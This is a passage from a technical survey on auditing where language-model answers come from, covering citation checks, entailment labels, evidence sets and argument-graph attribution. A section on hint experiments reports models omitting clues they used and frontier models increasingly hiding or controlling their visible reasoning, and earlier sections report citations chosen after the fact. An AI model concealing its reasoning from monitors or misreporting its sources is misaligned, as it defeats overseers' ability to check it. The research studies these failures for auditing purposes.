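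The entailment check uses another model to judge whether the passages support the claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that this check must fail because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their argument is good for ordinary passages but doesn't fully explain this result. In the edited passages, a parametric claim contradicts its citation, and the checkers still failed to flag the contradiction. A simple comparison of the dates would have caught these cases.

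Even the best signal mainly detects whether the model could produce the value without any context. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them, and only 29, or 13 percent, were parametric. Among these 220 claims, the AUROC of the best signal fell to 0.651. So if a passage scores near zero and the model can answer without it, the model may still have taken its answer from the passage.

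The signal is even harder to use because few claims are parametric. Suppose 82 of 1,000 claims are parametric, as for Qwen2.5-7B, and a detector catches 60 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of the contextual claims. It then flags 49 parametric claims and 184 contextual ones, so only 21 percent of its flags are correct. If missing a parametric claim is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, flagging helps only when the share of correct flags exceeds $1/(1+c)$. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, but the best result on any of the six models was 45 percent.

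Flagging could still make sense where a false source is much worse than an unnecessary check. When Abbas and colleagues counted a missed claim as five times as bad as an unnecessary check and flagged 35 percent of claims, the weighted error for Qwen2.5-14B fell by 46 percent. In practice, the number to examine also wouldn't be identified in advance, and scanning every number in an answer lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668.

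These results all come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and mostly from questions about dates. Only 16.5 percent of answers in a set of long explanations, and 21.8 percent in a set of questions with many answers, contained a value that could be edited. The contrast requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide, but substitution needs only the model's answers. Substitution may become less informative with stronger models if their answers dispute edited passages as often as Qwen2.5-14B's did.

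### Evidence from inside the model

Another approach is to look in the model's internal state for signs of whether an answer came from memory or from the passage. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three open models. When a model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to use its memory. When it couldn't, they left the name in. The classifiers distinguished the two cases with a macro-F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers that saw only the text. But each training example had only one usable source by design, and a near-zero score is most ambiguous when the model can use both its memory and the passage.

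Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four open models whether each answer came from the supplied document or their own knowledge. Models keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, so the experimenters could change the cached document after the model had answered. On their main set of simple factual questions, this never changed which source the model named, but copying the cached question and answer from a run in which it had named the other source always did, even though the words were identical. The model's report therefore depends on information stored in the cache while it was answering.

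That trace may mean that the model used the document, or just that the document contained the answer. Given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", a model answers "Paris" and cites the document, but it gives the same answer when the document is irrelevant. Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments don't separate these two possibilities.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation doesn't establish where an answer came from, because models also cite passages for claims they made from memory. In the substitution experiments, the four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89 to 100 percent of these parametric claims, about as often as for claims drawn from the context.

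Wallat and colleagues named this behavior post-rationalization and tested for it in Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another document without any supporting facts, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12 percent of the time when it was a random document, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

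These rates are much higher than the parametric shares that Abbas and colleagues found, but they measure something else. A model may take an answer from one passage and cite another, so a misplaced citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

The 55 percent is also hard to interpret without a control. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a smaller model, using documents it had already cited elsewhere. After they added words copied from a claim, the model still cited 79 to 90 percent of these documents somewhere in its new answer. Without the added words, the figure was 100 percent because they had chosen documents the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had copied, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

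van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions with relevant and irrelevant documents, then copied internal states between runs to see which ones made the model start a citation. One important factor was whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's representation of the answer itself was not among the most decisive. They conclude that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, though they traced this in only one small model.

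Rewarding correct final answers in training doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same small model. Two of them moved their citations to altered passages about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The study could have missed differences of a few percentage points but would probably have detected a difference of seven points.

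## Labelling passages and answers by what they say

Auditors can use the texts themselves as well as attribution scores, because a reader can tell whether a passage supports or undermines a claim without running the model being audited. Reading every passage by hand is slow, so auditors often have another model label them. They can label the answer the same way, including any explanation it gives for disregarding a source.

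### Three labels for a passage and a claim

Most automatic labels come from natural language inference. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) defines this as deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral toward another (the hypothesis). For example, "A little girl in a lush green field" contradicts "A little girl rides her ox in a desert". An entailment model learns the task from many labeled pairs. To label a passage, an auditor enters it as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and the model returns a probability for each label.

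A language-model judge is a general chat model prompted to do the same job. The prompt contains the passage, the claim and a list of labels, so an auditor can add a label without training a model.

The usual three labels don't cover undercutting. In the drug example, A (the first trial) should count as supporting "the drug works", although a strict entailment model might label it neutral because one trial doesn't guarantee the claim. B (the opposing trial) contradicts the claim. C (the faulty instruments) gets the same neutral label as D (the company history), because it contains no information about what the drug does.

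Leave-one-out confuses C with B instead. The two results together separate all three passages, at least for a model that matches the ideal reader:

| Passage, with A in the context | Label toward "the drug works" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| B, an opposing trial | Contradicting | −2.2 |
| C, faulty instruments | Neutral | −2.2 |
| D, the company history | Neutral | 0 |

However, a neutral label with a strongly negative score is only a lead, and it still needs to be checked by running the control with a notice about an unrelated trial.

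A judge that sees A, C and the claim together can also look for undercutting directly. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) does this when turning a text into an argument graph. For each attack on a conclusion, the system shows a model the inferences involving that conclusion and asks whether the attack is really on one of them. Such judgments are hard to check because there is little labeled data. *AKReF* (2025), which proposes a way to represent arguments, notes that undercutting attacks couldn't be identified from existing datasets. The distinction is familiar from reasoning tests, though. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), which compares models with people, lists challenging the thesis, finding flaws in the evidence and breaking the link between the evidence and the thesis as separate ways to weaken an argument.

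### Strengtheners and weakeners

The nearest large-scale alternative comes from research on defeasible inference, where new information can weaken a conclusion that seemed reasonable. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Defeasible NLI dataset. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and an update. The update is a strengthener if a person judges that it makes the hypothesis more likely, and a weakener if they judge that it makes the hypothesis less likely. In one example, people sitting around a rectangular table seem to be in a work meeting, but the update that they are toddlers makes this less likely.

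With $P$ for the premise, $H$ for the hypothesis and $U$ for the update, a weakener is an update for which

$$p(H \mid P, U) < p(H \mid P).$$

If A is the premise and "the drug works" is the hypothesis, C is a weakener, which is an improvement on "neutral". But B is a weakener too, so these labels can't distinguish rebutting from undercutting either. The classification task has only two labels, and neither fits an update like D that changes nothing.

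The toddlers are closer to a rebutting passage, because they make a work meeting unlikely whether or not there is a table. The same is true of an example in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024), where people on a stage seem to be performing for an audience but turn out to be rehearsing. A model could label both examples correctly without understanding undercutting.

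Asking the judge about C twice, once with A and once without, would help. If the judge finds that C weakens the claim only when A is given, it is treating C as undercutting. This is the interaction test with the judge's reading in place of the audited model's log-odds. A mismatch between the two would suggest that the audited model used C differently from what the text warrants, or that the judge misread the text.

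Defeasible NLI also includes a writing task, which is much harder than choosing a label. Rudinger and colleagues found that models trained on the data wrote a successful strengthener or weakener up to 68 percent of the time. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) extends the idea to causal claims. It sets a useful standard that any numerical measure of causal strength should rise when someone adds a supporting fact and fall when they add a defeater.

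### How reliable are labels of support?

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) audited eight automatic scorers used to check whether a source supports a statement. One stress test took sentences from reference answers and, for each sentence, mixed the question's own passages with five distractors from other questions, chosen because they shared many words with the sentence. The entailment model ranked one of the question's own passages first 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for simple word overlap and 93.4 percent for semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of meaning.

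For this result, a choice counted as right if the passage came from the same question, and nobody judged whether it supported the sentence. The reference sentences combine facts from several passages, so often no single passage entails them. Similarity is good at finding passages on the same topic, but A and B are on the same topic and have opposite implications.

The tests with human labels of support are more informative. The table shows each scorer's AUROC for distinguishing supported from unsupported statements. BERTScore is a similarity measure, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

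| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| VitaminC (short factual claims) | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The same entailment model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but performed close to chance on LFQA. Long answers alone don't explain the failure, because the model did well on HAGRID, which also has long answers. Past performance was also a poor guide to choosing a scorer. When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on a fourth, it fell short of the best scorer for that dataset by 0.17 on average. They recommend testing scorers on a labeled sample of the material to be scored.

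A language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on four datasets. It cost about 100 times as much, and it gave no usable score for 15 percent of the sampled items. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). They therefore often made the same mistakes, which limits the value of using one to check the other.

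A passage can be correctly labelled as supporting a statement and still be a poor source. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of a science-fiction film script that explains inertia correctly but is a worse source than a physics book. They had people rate citations from 1 to 5. For individual statements, a standard entailment measure correlated with these ratings at 0.41. Their own measure, which also uses the question, the rest of the response and the passages that the model hadn't cited, reached 0.73, though it also ran on a more capable model.

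### Contradictions are harder to find

All these tests concern support. The clearest evidence on contradiction comes from a biomedical track at the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. Each system received a sentence from an answer to a health question and had to search 26.8 million abstracts for up to three new ones that supported the sentence and up to three that contradicted it.

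Experts graded 244 of the abstracts that the systems returned, covering ten questions. On average, 68 percent of the abstracts that the best systems offered as supporting gave at least partial support. For contradictions, the best precision was 8.3 percent and the best recall was 10 percent, both from the organizers' baseline, which used an entailment model. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, write that four of the eight systems in the expert evaluation scored zero on both strict contradiction measures, but their table of results shows three.

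Part of the problem is that contradictions are rare. The organizers' formula sets recall to zero for any sentence without a contradicting abstract among those the experts graded, so a perfect system might have scored well below 100 percent. Ten questions are also a small sample. But an automatic evaluation of all the sentences showed a similar gap, with best F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 67.7 for support and 15.7 for contradiction.

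Sahoo and colleagues, who entered one of the systems, first tested it on 188 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts. They measured how near the top of the list the first correct abstract appeared, with 1 as the best score. For contradictions, labeling whole abstracts scored 0.156, while labeling each sentence separately scored 0.750. The final version kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of", which helps with explicit denials but would discard a contradiction stated in positive terms. In the official test, which had about 5,000 times as many abstracts, the system's contradiction precision was 5 percent.

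One of their examples also shows that the order of the two texts matters. The claim linked the protein ALDH1 to better outcomes in breast cancer, while the abstract linked it to a poor prognosis. The entailment model gave contradiction a probability of 0.99 with the abstract as the premise, but gave entailment a probability of 1.00 with the claim as the premise. An earlier version of the system averaged the two directions, so it scored contradiction and entailment about equally even though the texts clearly contradict each other.

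The TREC scores probably understate how well labeling works for an auditor who already has the context, because the auditor doesn't have to search millions of abstracts. The scores are still a reason not to treat a missing "contradicting" label as proof that nothing in the context opposes the claim.

### Evidence sets with a guarantee

One response to unreliable labels is to show a person several candidates and control how often the good ones are missing. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this separately for supporting and refuting passages. For the supporting side, the method works as follows:

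1. Collect $n$ claims for which people have marked supporting passages. For each claim, record the highest support probability that an entailment model gives to any of them.
2. Sort these values from highest to lowest and choose the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 claims and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th value.
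3. For a new claim, keep every passage whose support probability is at least as high as the cut-off.

If $E^+$ is the set of passages that truly support the claim and $\hat{E}^+$ is the set the method keeps, then

$$\Pr\big(\hat{E}^+ \text{ contains at least one passage from } E^+\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The refuting side has the same guarantee. When a claim has evidence on both sides, the probability of including some of each is at least $1 - 2\alpha$. The guarantee holds only if the new claim comes from the same kind of material as the labeled ones and the candidates include a true supporting or refuting passage. It holds even with a poor entailment model, because a poor model leads to a looser cut-off and larger sets.

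Jenkins and Cardei tested the method on VitaminC, which pairs each claim with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. The count is 40,625 in one revision and 40,627 in another, and the method put the two revisions in opposite sets. With a target of 90 percent, it included a supporting passage for 92.1 percent of the claims that had one, and a refuting passage for 92.9 percent. To reach the target, it had to accept any passage with a support probability above about 0.08. The supporting sets averaged 3.3 passages, and on average people had marked fewer than half of the passages in a set as supporting.

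On FEVER, another set of factual claims, the figures fell to 83.3 and 81.5 percent, probably because claims from different groups of Wikipedia pages behaved differently. The method can also give a verdict by comparing the strongest passage on each side, but the guarantee doesn't cover verdicts. With a weaker entailment model, supporting coverage on VitaminC fell only to 87.7 percent, but verdict accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.52. In a small trial with live retrieval, the method gave a verdict on all 142 claims that had no evidence on either side.

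Because the method scores each passage separately, C would normally end up in neither set. Someone using the sets to check the drug claim would see both trials but not the notice about the instruments.

### Showing both sides to a reader

Labels can also help people examine an answer. *Attribution Gradients*, by Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), presents an interface for answers about scientific papers. A reader clicks on a sentence to see the separate claims it makes. When the reader chooses a claim, colored bars show how many excerpts support or contradict it, and whether they do so directly or by citing other papers. The reader can open each excerpt in its original paper, next to a short explanation of how it relates to the claim, or open a paper that the excerpt cites. GPT-5.1 finds and labels the excerpts.

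In a study with 15 graduate and medical students, each participant reviewed one claim with this interface and another with a chat tool that answered questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used rated the revisions' faithfulness to the evidence, and the average was 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chat tool. Eight revisions included both supporting and contradicting evidence, and six of those were written after using the new interface.

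The interface draws excerpts from every source the answer cites, because sources cited for one sentence often had evidence relevant to another. This suits a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. But the attribution is corroborative, so an excerpt, whether red or black, may have had no influence on the answer.

### Testing stated reasons with hints

A judge can also label the model's answer. When a model writes "I set this source aside because the trial was small", the judge can easily record that it rejected the source and the reason it gave. The sentence may not accurately describe how the model reached its verdict, and researchers usually study this by adding hints to the prompt.

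In a hint experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to a particular option. If the answer changes to that option when the clue is present, the clue probably caused the change, although some answers change by chance. The experimenters then check whether the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, mentions the clue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models clues such as a remark that a professor favored one option, or an answer in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clues it used about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models directly which information their answers depended on, and found similar results for most of them.

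A model can follow a simple clue without writing out any steps, then give an unrelated justification. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes this kind of rationalization from reasoning that the model needs to write down to solve the problem. When the researchers made the behavior they were looking for hard enough to require written steps, it showed up in the reasoning.

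That reassurance may not last. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. So as models improve, fewer tasks will force them to write down the steps that matter. The institute adds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

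### What a stated rejection proves

Hint experiments mostly catch omissions, where a model uses something and doesn't mention it. A stated rejection makes a positive claim that can be wrong in two ways: the model may have relied on the source after all, or it may have set the source aside for a different reason. Suppose a model concludes that the drug works and writes that it set B aside because the trial had only 40 patients. An auditor could ask for fresh answers with B deleted, with B as it is, and with B edited to report 4,000 patients. The log-odds of "works" over "doesn't work" might follow any of these patterns:

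| What happened | Without B | B with 40 patients | B with 4,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model set B aside because it was small | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0 |
| The model set B aside for another reason | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B still had a large effect | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model could write the same sentence about the 40 patients in all three cases. In the second case, it may have dismissed B because of what it learned in training, and would have found some other fault if the trial had been larger. In the third case, it still concludes that the drug works, but B has removed most of its confidence.

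A rejection that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it and is at best an accurate report, but one that comes before may have helped produce the verdict, even if the model wrote the rejection for some other reason.

A specific rejection shows that the model took B into account if deleting B makes the sentence about the 40 patients far less likely. A judge or a person can then check whether the objection is true of B and whether it is a good reason to discount the trial. But the sentence doesn't show how much B affected the verdict.

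## Scoring reasons in an explicit argument graph

Labels like those in the previous section each describe one passage and one claim. An auditor can also label how the passages relate to each other, draw the whole argument as a graph, and compute how well it supports the claim. Attribution methods exist for these graphs too. Because the graph shows every attack and support, an auditor can check how much of the argument's structure a list of attribution scores preserves.

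### From passages to strengths

A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks, a set of supports, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. Every attack or support is an arrow from one argument to another, and no arrow can be both. The base score is the weight an argument has before anyone considers the others. A rule then turns the base scores into final strengths, also between 0 and 1. Dung's graphs, by contrast, have only attacks and no weights.

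One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, use it to check whether a summary preserves the balance of arguments for and against a proposal. To find an argument's strength, the rule combines the strengths $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of its supporters into one number,

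$$v^+ = 1 - (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_n),$$

and combines its attackers into $v^-$ in the same way. Either number is 0 if there is nothing to combine. If the argument's base score is $\tau$, its final strength is

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau - \tau\,(v^- - v^+) & \text{if } v^- \ge v^+, \\ \tau + (1-\tau)(v^+ - v^-) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Attackers therefore pull the argument toward 0 and supporters pull it toward 1.

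The drug example makes a small graph. A (the first trial) supports the claim that the drug works, and B (the opposing trial) attacks it. C (the notice about faulty instruments) attacks A, and E (the letter clearing the instruments) attacks C. D, the company history, has no arrows. Suppose the claim has a base score of 0.5 and each passage has 0.8. The calculation starts with the passages that nothing attacks or supports:

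1. B and E keep their base scores of 0.8.
2. E attacks C, so C falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16.
3. C attacks A, so A falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.672.
4. A supports the claim and B attacks it, so the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.672) = 0.436.

The claim's final strength is slightly below 0.5 because E, with a base score of only 0.8, doesn't fully cancel C. With a base score of 1, E would reduce C to 0, and the two trials would balance exactly. These strengths aren't probabilities, so 0.436 doesn't mean that the drug has a 43.6 percent chance of working.

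### Removal, gradient and Shapley scores

*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to score an argument's contribution to a claim. Three of them have counterparts among the methods for language models.

An argument's removal score is the claim's strength minus the claim's strength after the argument is deleted, as in leave-one-out. Without E, C stays at 0.8, A drops to 0.16 and the claim drops from 0.436 to 0.18, so E's removal score is 0.256.

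The gradient score is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as the argument's base score changes. Writing $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ for the base scores of the four connected passages, the claim's strength is

$$\sigma = 0.5 + 0.5\,\big(a\,[1 - c\,(1-e)] - b\big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $e$ is $0.5\,ac$, so E scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The Shapley score again averages over every order in which the reasons can be added. E changes the claim only if A and C are already present. E comes after both in a third of the orders and adds 0.256 in each, so its score is 0.085.

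| Passage | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, supports the claim | 0.336 | 0.420 | 0.325 |
| B, attacks the claim | −0.400 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| C, attacks A | −0.064 | −0.080 | −0.075 |
| D, no arrows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, attacks C | 0.256 | 0.320 | 0.085 |
| Sum | 0.128 | 0.160 | −0.064 |

E has a positive score in every column, although its only arrow is an attack, because it attacks an argument that hurts the claim. Cunningham and colleagues call an argument "pro" if a path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. A has none and E has two, so both are pro, while B and C have one each and are con. The sign of a score therefore shows whether an argument helps or hurts the claim in this graph, not whether its own arrows are supports or attacks.

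The size of a score can also mislead. C looks almost harmless at −0.064 because E attacks it. Kampik and colleagues also study a variant that deletes the arrows pointing at an argument, then measures the effect of removing that argument. C then scores −0.32, which is the effect it would have if E didn't attack it.

### Different arguments with the same scores

Two different graphs can produce the same scores. In one, A supports the claim and C attacks A, and all three have the same base scores as before. In the other, A is a weaker trial with a base score of 0.48, and a trial B with a base score of 0.32 attacks the claim directly.

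| | C attacks A | B attacks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim's final strength | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Shapley score of A | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Shapley score of C or B | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Claim's strength without A | 0.50 | 0.34 |

A reader cannot tell from the final strength and the Shapley scores whether the second passage undercuts A or rebuts the claim. The last row separates the two cases, because C has no effect once A is removed, while B still lowers the claim's strength. This is the interaction test again. It is needed even though nothing about the graph is hidden or uncertain, because reducing each passage to a single number discards the graph's structure.

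Two supporting trials also interact under DF-QuAD, as they do on the probability scale. When each has a base score of 0.8, the first raises the claim's score by 0.4 and the second adds only 0.08. Their interaction is −0.32, the same as that of A and C, so the test must still use each passage's separate effects.

For similar reasons, *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) scores groups of arguments. In one of the paper's graphs, deleting either of two arguments alone strengthens the claim, but deleting both weakens it, so each argument has a negative removal score while the pair has a positive one. Other researchers score the arrows instead of the arguments, which retains more of the structure but requires a graph.

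### What each kind of score guarantees

Kampik and colleagues judge the scores by principles that a user might expect them to satisfy. They cover five rules for computing strengths and only graphs without loops. For DF-QuAD, the results are:

| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the claim's strength has changed, some argument has a nonzero score | No | No | Yes |
| The scores add up to the change in the claim's strength | No | No | Yes |
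| An argument with no path to the claim scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The sign matches the effect of slightly raising the argument's base score | No | Yes | No |
| The sign matches the effect of deleting the argument | Yes | No | No |

A "no" means the principle fails in at least one graph. The other four rules give the same results, except that removal and gradient scores also satisfy the first principle under two of those rules.

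The drug example illustrates the second principle. The claim's value fell from 0.5 to 0.436, a change of −0.064. The Shapley scores add up to that change, while the removal scores add up to 0.128, which is wrong in both size and sign.

The first principle fails when two attackers both have a strength of 1. Either one is enough to lower a claim from 0.5 to 0, so deleting or slightly weakening the other changes nothing. Both therefore get removal and gradient scores of zero, even though together they caused the drop. Copies of a passage cause the same problem for leave-one-out. Shapley scores split the drop equally, giving each attacker −0.25.

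No score can satisfy both of the last two principles, because the effects they describe can have opposite signs. In another of Kampik and colleagues' graphs, one argument supports three others, of which one supports the claim and two attack it. The first argument could be a letter vouching for a laboratory, and the other three could be the laboratory's trials, one favorable and two unfavorable. The trials have base scores of 0, so they affect the claim only because the letter supports them. If the letter's base score is 0.8, deleting the letter raises the claim from 0.42 to 0.5, which makes the removal score negative. But raising the letter's base score slightly also raises the claim, so the gradient is positive. Both signs are correct, so a user has to decide whether to measure the effect of deleting an argument or of slightly changing its base score.

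An argument can score higher than a second argument that lies on every path from the first to the claim, although the second would seem to matter at least as much. In the drug example, E can affect the claim only through C, yet E's removal score is four times as large as C's. This can happen with almost every combination of score and rule, and Kampik and colleagues could not show that any score prevents it under any of the five rules.

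### Explaining why one conclusion is stronger than another

A graph can contain several competing conclusions, such as different treatments for one patient. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) scores each argument by how much it favors one conclusion over another. This score is the argument's ordinary score for the first conclusion minus its ordinary score for the second. It is the graph version of the contrastive attribution target.

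They also show that subtraction is the only reasonable way to combine the two scores if three conditions hold. Swapping the conclusions must reverse the sign. An argument that affects only the first conclusion must keep its ordinary score. The score for X over Z must equal the score for X over Y plus the score for Y over Z.

In the paper's medical example, which is invented and not clinically validated, the graph favors antiviral therapy over antibiotics. Asthma counts against both treatments about equally, so its contrastive score is close to zero. A raised white blood cell count hardly affects the score for antivirals but strongly supports antibiotics, so among the symptoms it is the main reason against preferring antivirals.

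A second example shows that an ordinary score can miss an influence. Yin and colleagues trained a small neural network to sort criminal defendants into low, medium and high risk, altering the training labels so that it would learn a racial bias. They then translated the network into an argument graph. For one defendant, changing only the recorded race from African-American to Caucasian moved the prediction from medium to low, yet race had the smallest of the eight scores for "medium", at −0.0175. When the scores were computed for "medium" over "low" instead, race had the largest, at 0.2764. Across 141 similar cases, switching to the comparative scores raised the average rank of race from 5.16 to 2.62, where 1 is the most important.

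But contrastive scores leave the arguments' roles just as unclear. Yin and colleagues point out that a positive score can mean that an argument supports the first conclusion more strongly than the second, attacks the first less strongly, or supports the first and attacks the second.

### ArgRAG

So far the graphs have only described arguments. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, use one to decide whether a claim is true. Their system works in five steps:

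1. It retrieves the five or ten passages that best match the claim.
2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The system discards the irrelevant ones.
3. The model lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The system draws these arrows in both directions.
4. Every argument gets a base score of 0.5, and a fixed rule computes the final strengths.
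5. The verdict is "true" if the claim's strength is at least 0.5, and "false" otherwise.

The rule, called quadratic energy, adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. If the result $x$ is positive, the argument's strength moves toward 1 by a fraction $x^2/(1+x^2)$ of the remaining distance. If $x$ is negative, the strength moves toward 0 in the same way.

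In Zhu and colleagues' example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two passages support it (final strengths 0.52 and 0.61) and a third contradicts it (0.39). The claim's strength rises to 0.67, so the verdict is "true". A user who trusts the contradicting study more can change the base scores. Lowering one supporting passage's base score to 0.1 and raising the contradicting passage's to 0.9 reduces the claim's strength to 0.46 and reverses the verdict.

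The main tests used health claims with passages from Wikipedia (PubHealth) and claims by US presidential candidates with passages from Reddit (RAGuard). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. Methods that used passages were given ten.

| Claims and model | No passages | Model reads the passages and answers | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 73.5 | 83.8 |
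| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 72.2 | 85.5 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 71.3 | 81.3 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5 | 71.6 | 80.4 |

ArgRAG did best in every row, but much of its lead over the middle column is due to the passages making these models worse. Its gain over using no passages is between 1 and 8 percentage points. Some of ArgRAG's correct verdicts also don't come from a graph, because the system asks the model to answer from memory if it labels every passage irrelevant. All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may be less easily misled by poor passages.

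Including arrows between passages improved results, especially on the Reddit material, although a version without them still did better than using no passages. Replacing quadratic energy with DF-QuAD made little difference. Setting every base score to 0.5 worked better than setting the scores by how well each passage matched the claim.

Equal base scores are a weakness when some sources are much more reliable than others. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested methods on questions about simulated people whose plans, self-reports and device logs disagreed. Their adaptation of ArgRAG reduced to a majority vote and was right about 69 percent of the time. Picking the best single source for each question reached 77.3 percent, and a method that learned how each source tends to be wrong reached 80.3 percent. The adaptation used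 five short answers per question instead of passages, so this result tests equal weighting more than the full ArgRAG system.

### Attacking an inference

Undercutting passages attack the *step* from evidence to conclusion, but an ordinary argument graph can't represent this because its arrows always point at arguments. The drug example got around this by letting C attack A as a whole, which works as long as A matters only for blood pressure. If A also reported that many patients felt dizzy, the graph would weaken A's support for conclusions about both blood pressure and dizziness, even though faulty blood pressure instruments are no reason to doubt that patients felt dizzy.

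One solution is to make the step an argument of its own. The readings ("blood pressure fell in the patients who took the drug") support an intermediate argument ("this trial shows that the drug works"), which supports the claim. C attacks only the intermediate argument. That argument gets a base score of 0, because without the readings it has no force. With 0.8 for the readings and for C, DF-QuAD gives:

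| Passages in the graph | Strength of the readings | Strength of the step | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Readings only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C only | – | 0 | 0.5 |
| Readings and C | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

C has no effect on its own but completely cancels the trial's support, as it does for the ideal reader. The readings keep their full strength throughout, so A's report of dizziness could still support a claim about side effects.

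ArgRAG has no such intermediate arguments. A more basic problem is that it discards passages labeled irrelevant before comparing the passages with each other. A model that follows the labeling instructions should call C irrelevant, just as an entailment model would call it neutral. Only A would remain, so the claim would rise to 0.6 and the verdict would be "true", with the notice having no effect.

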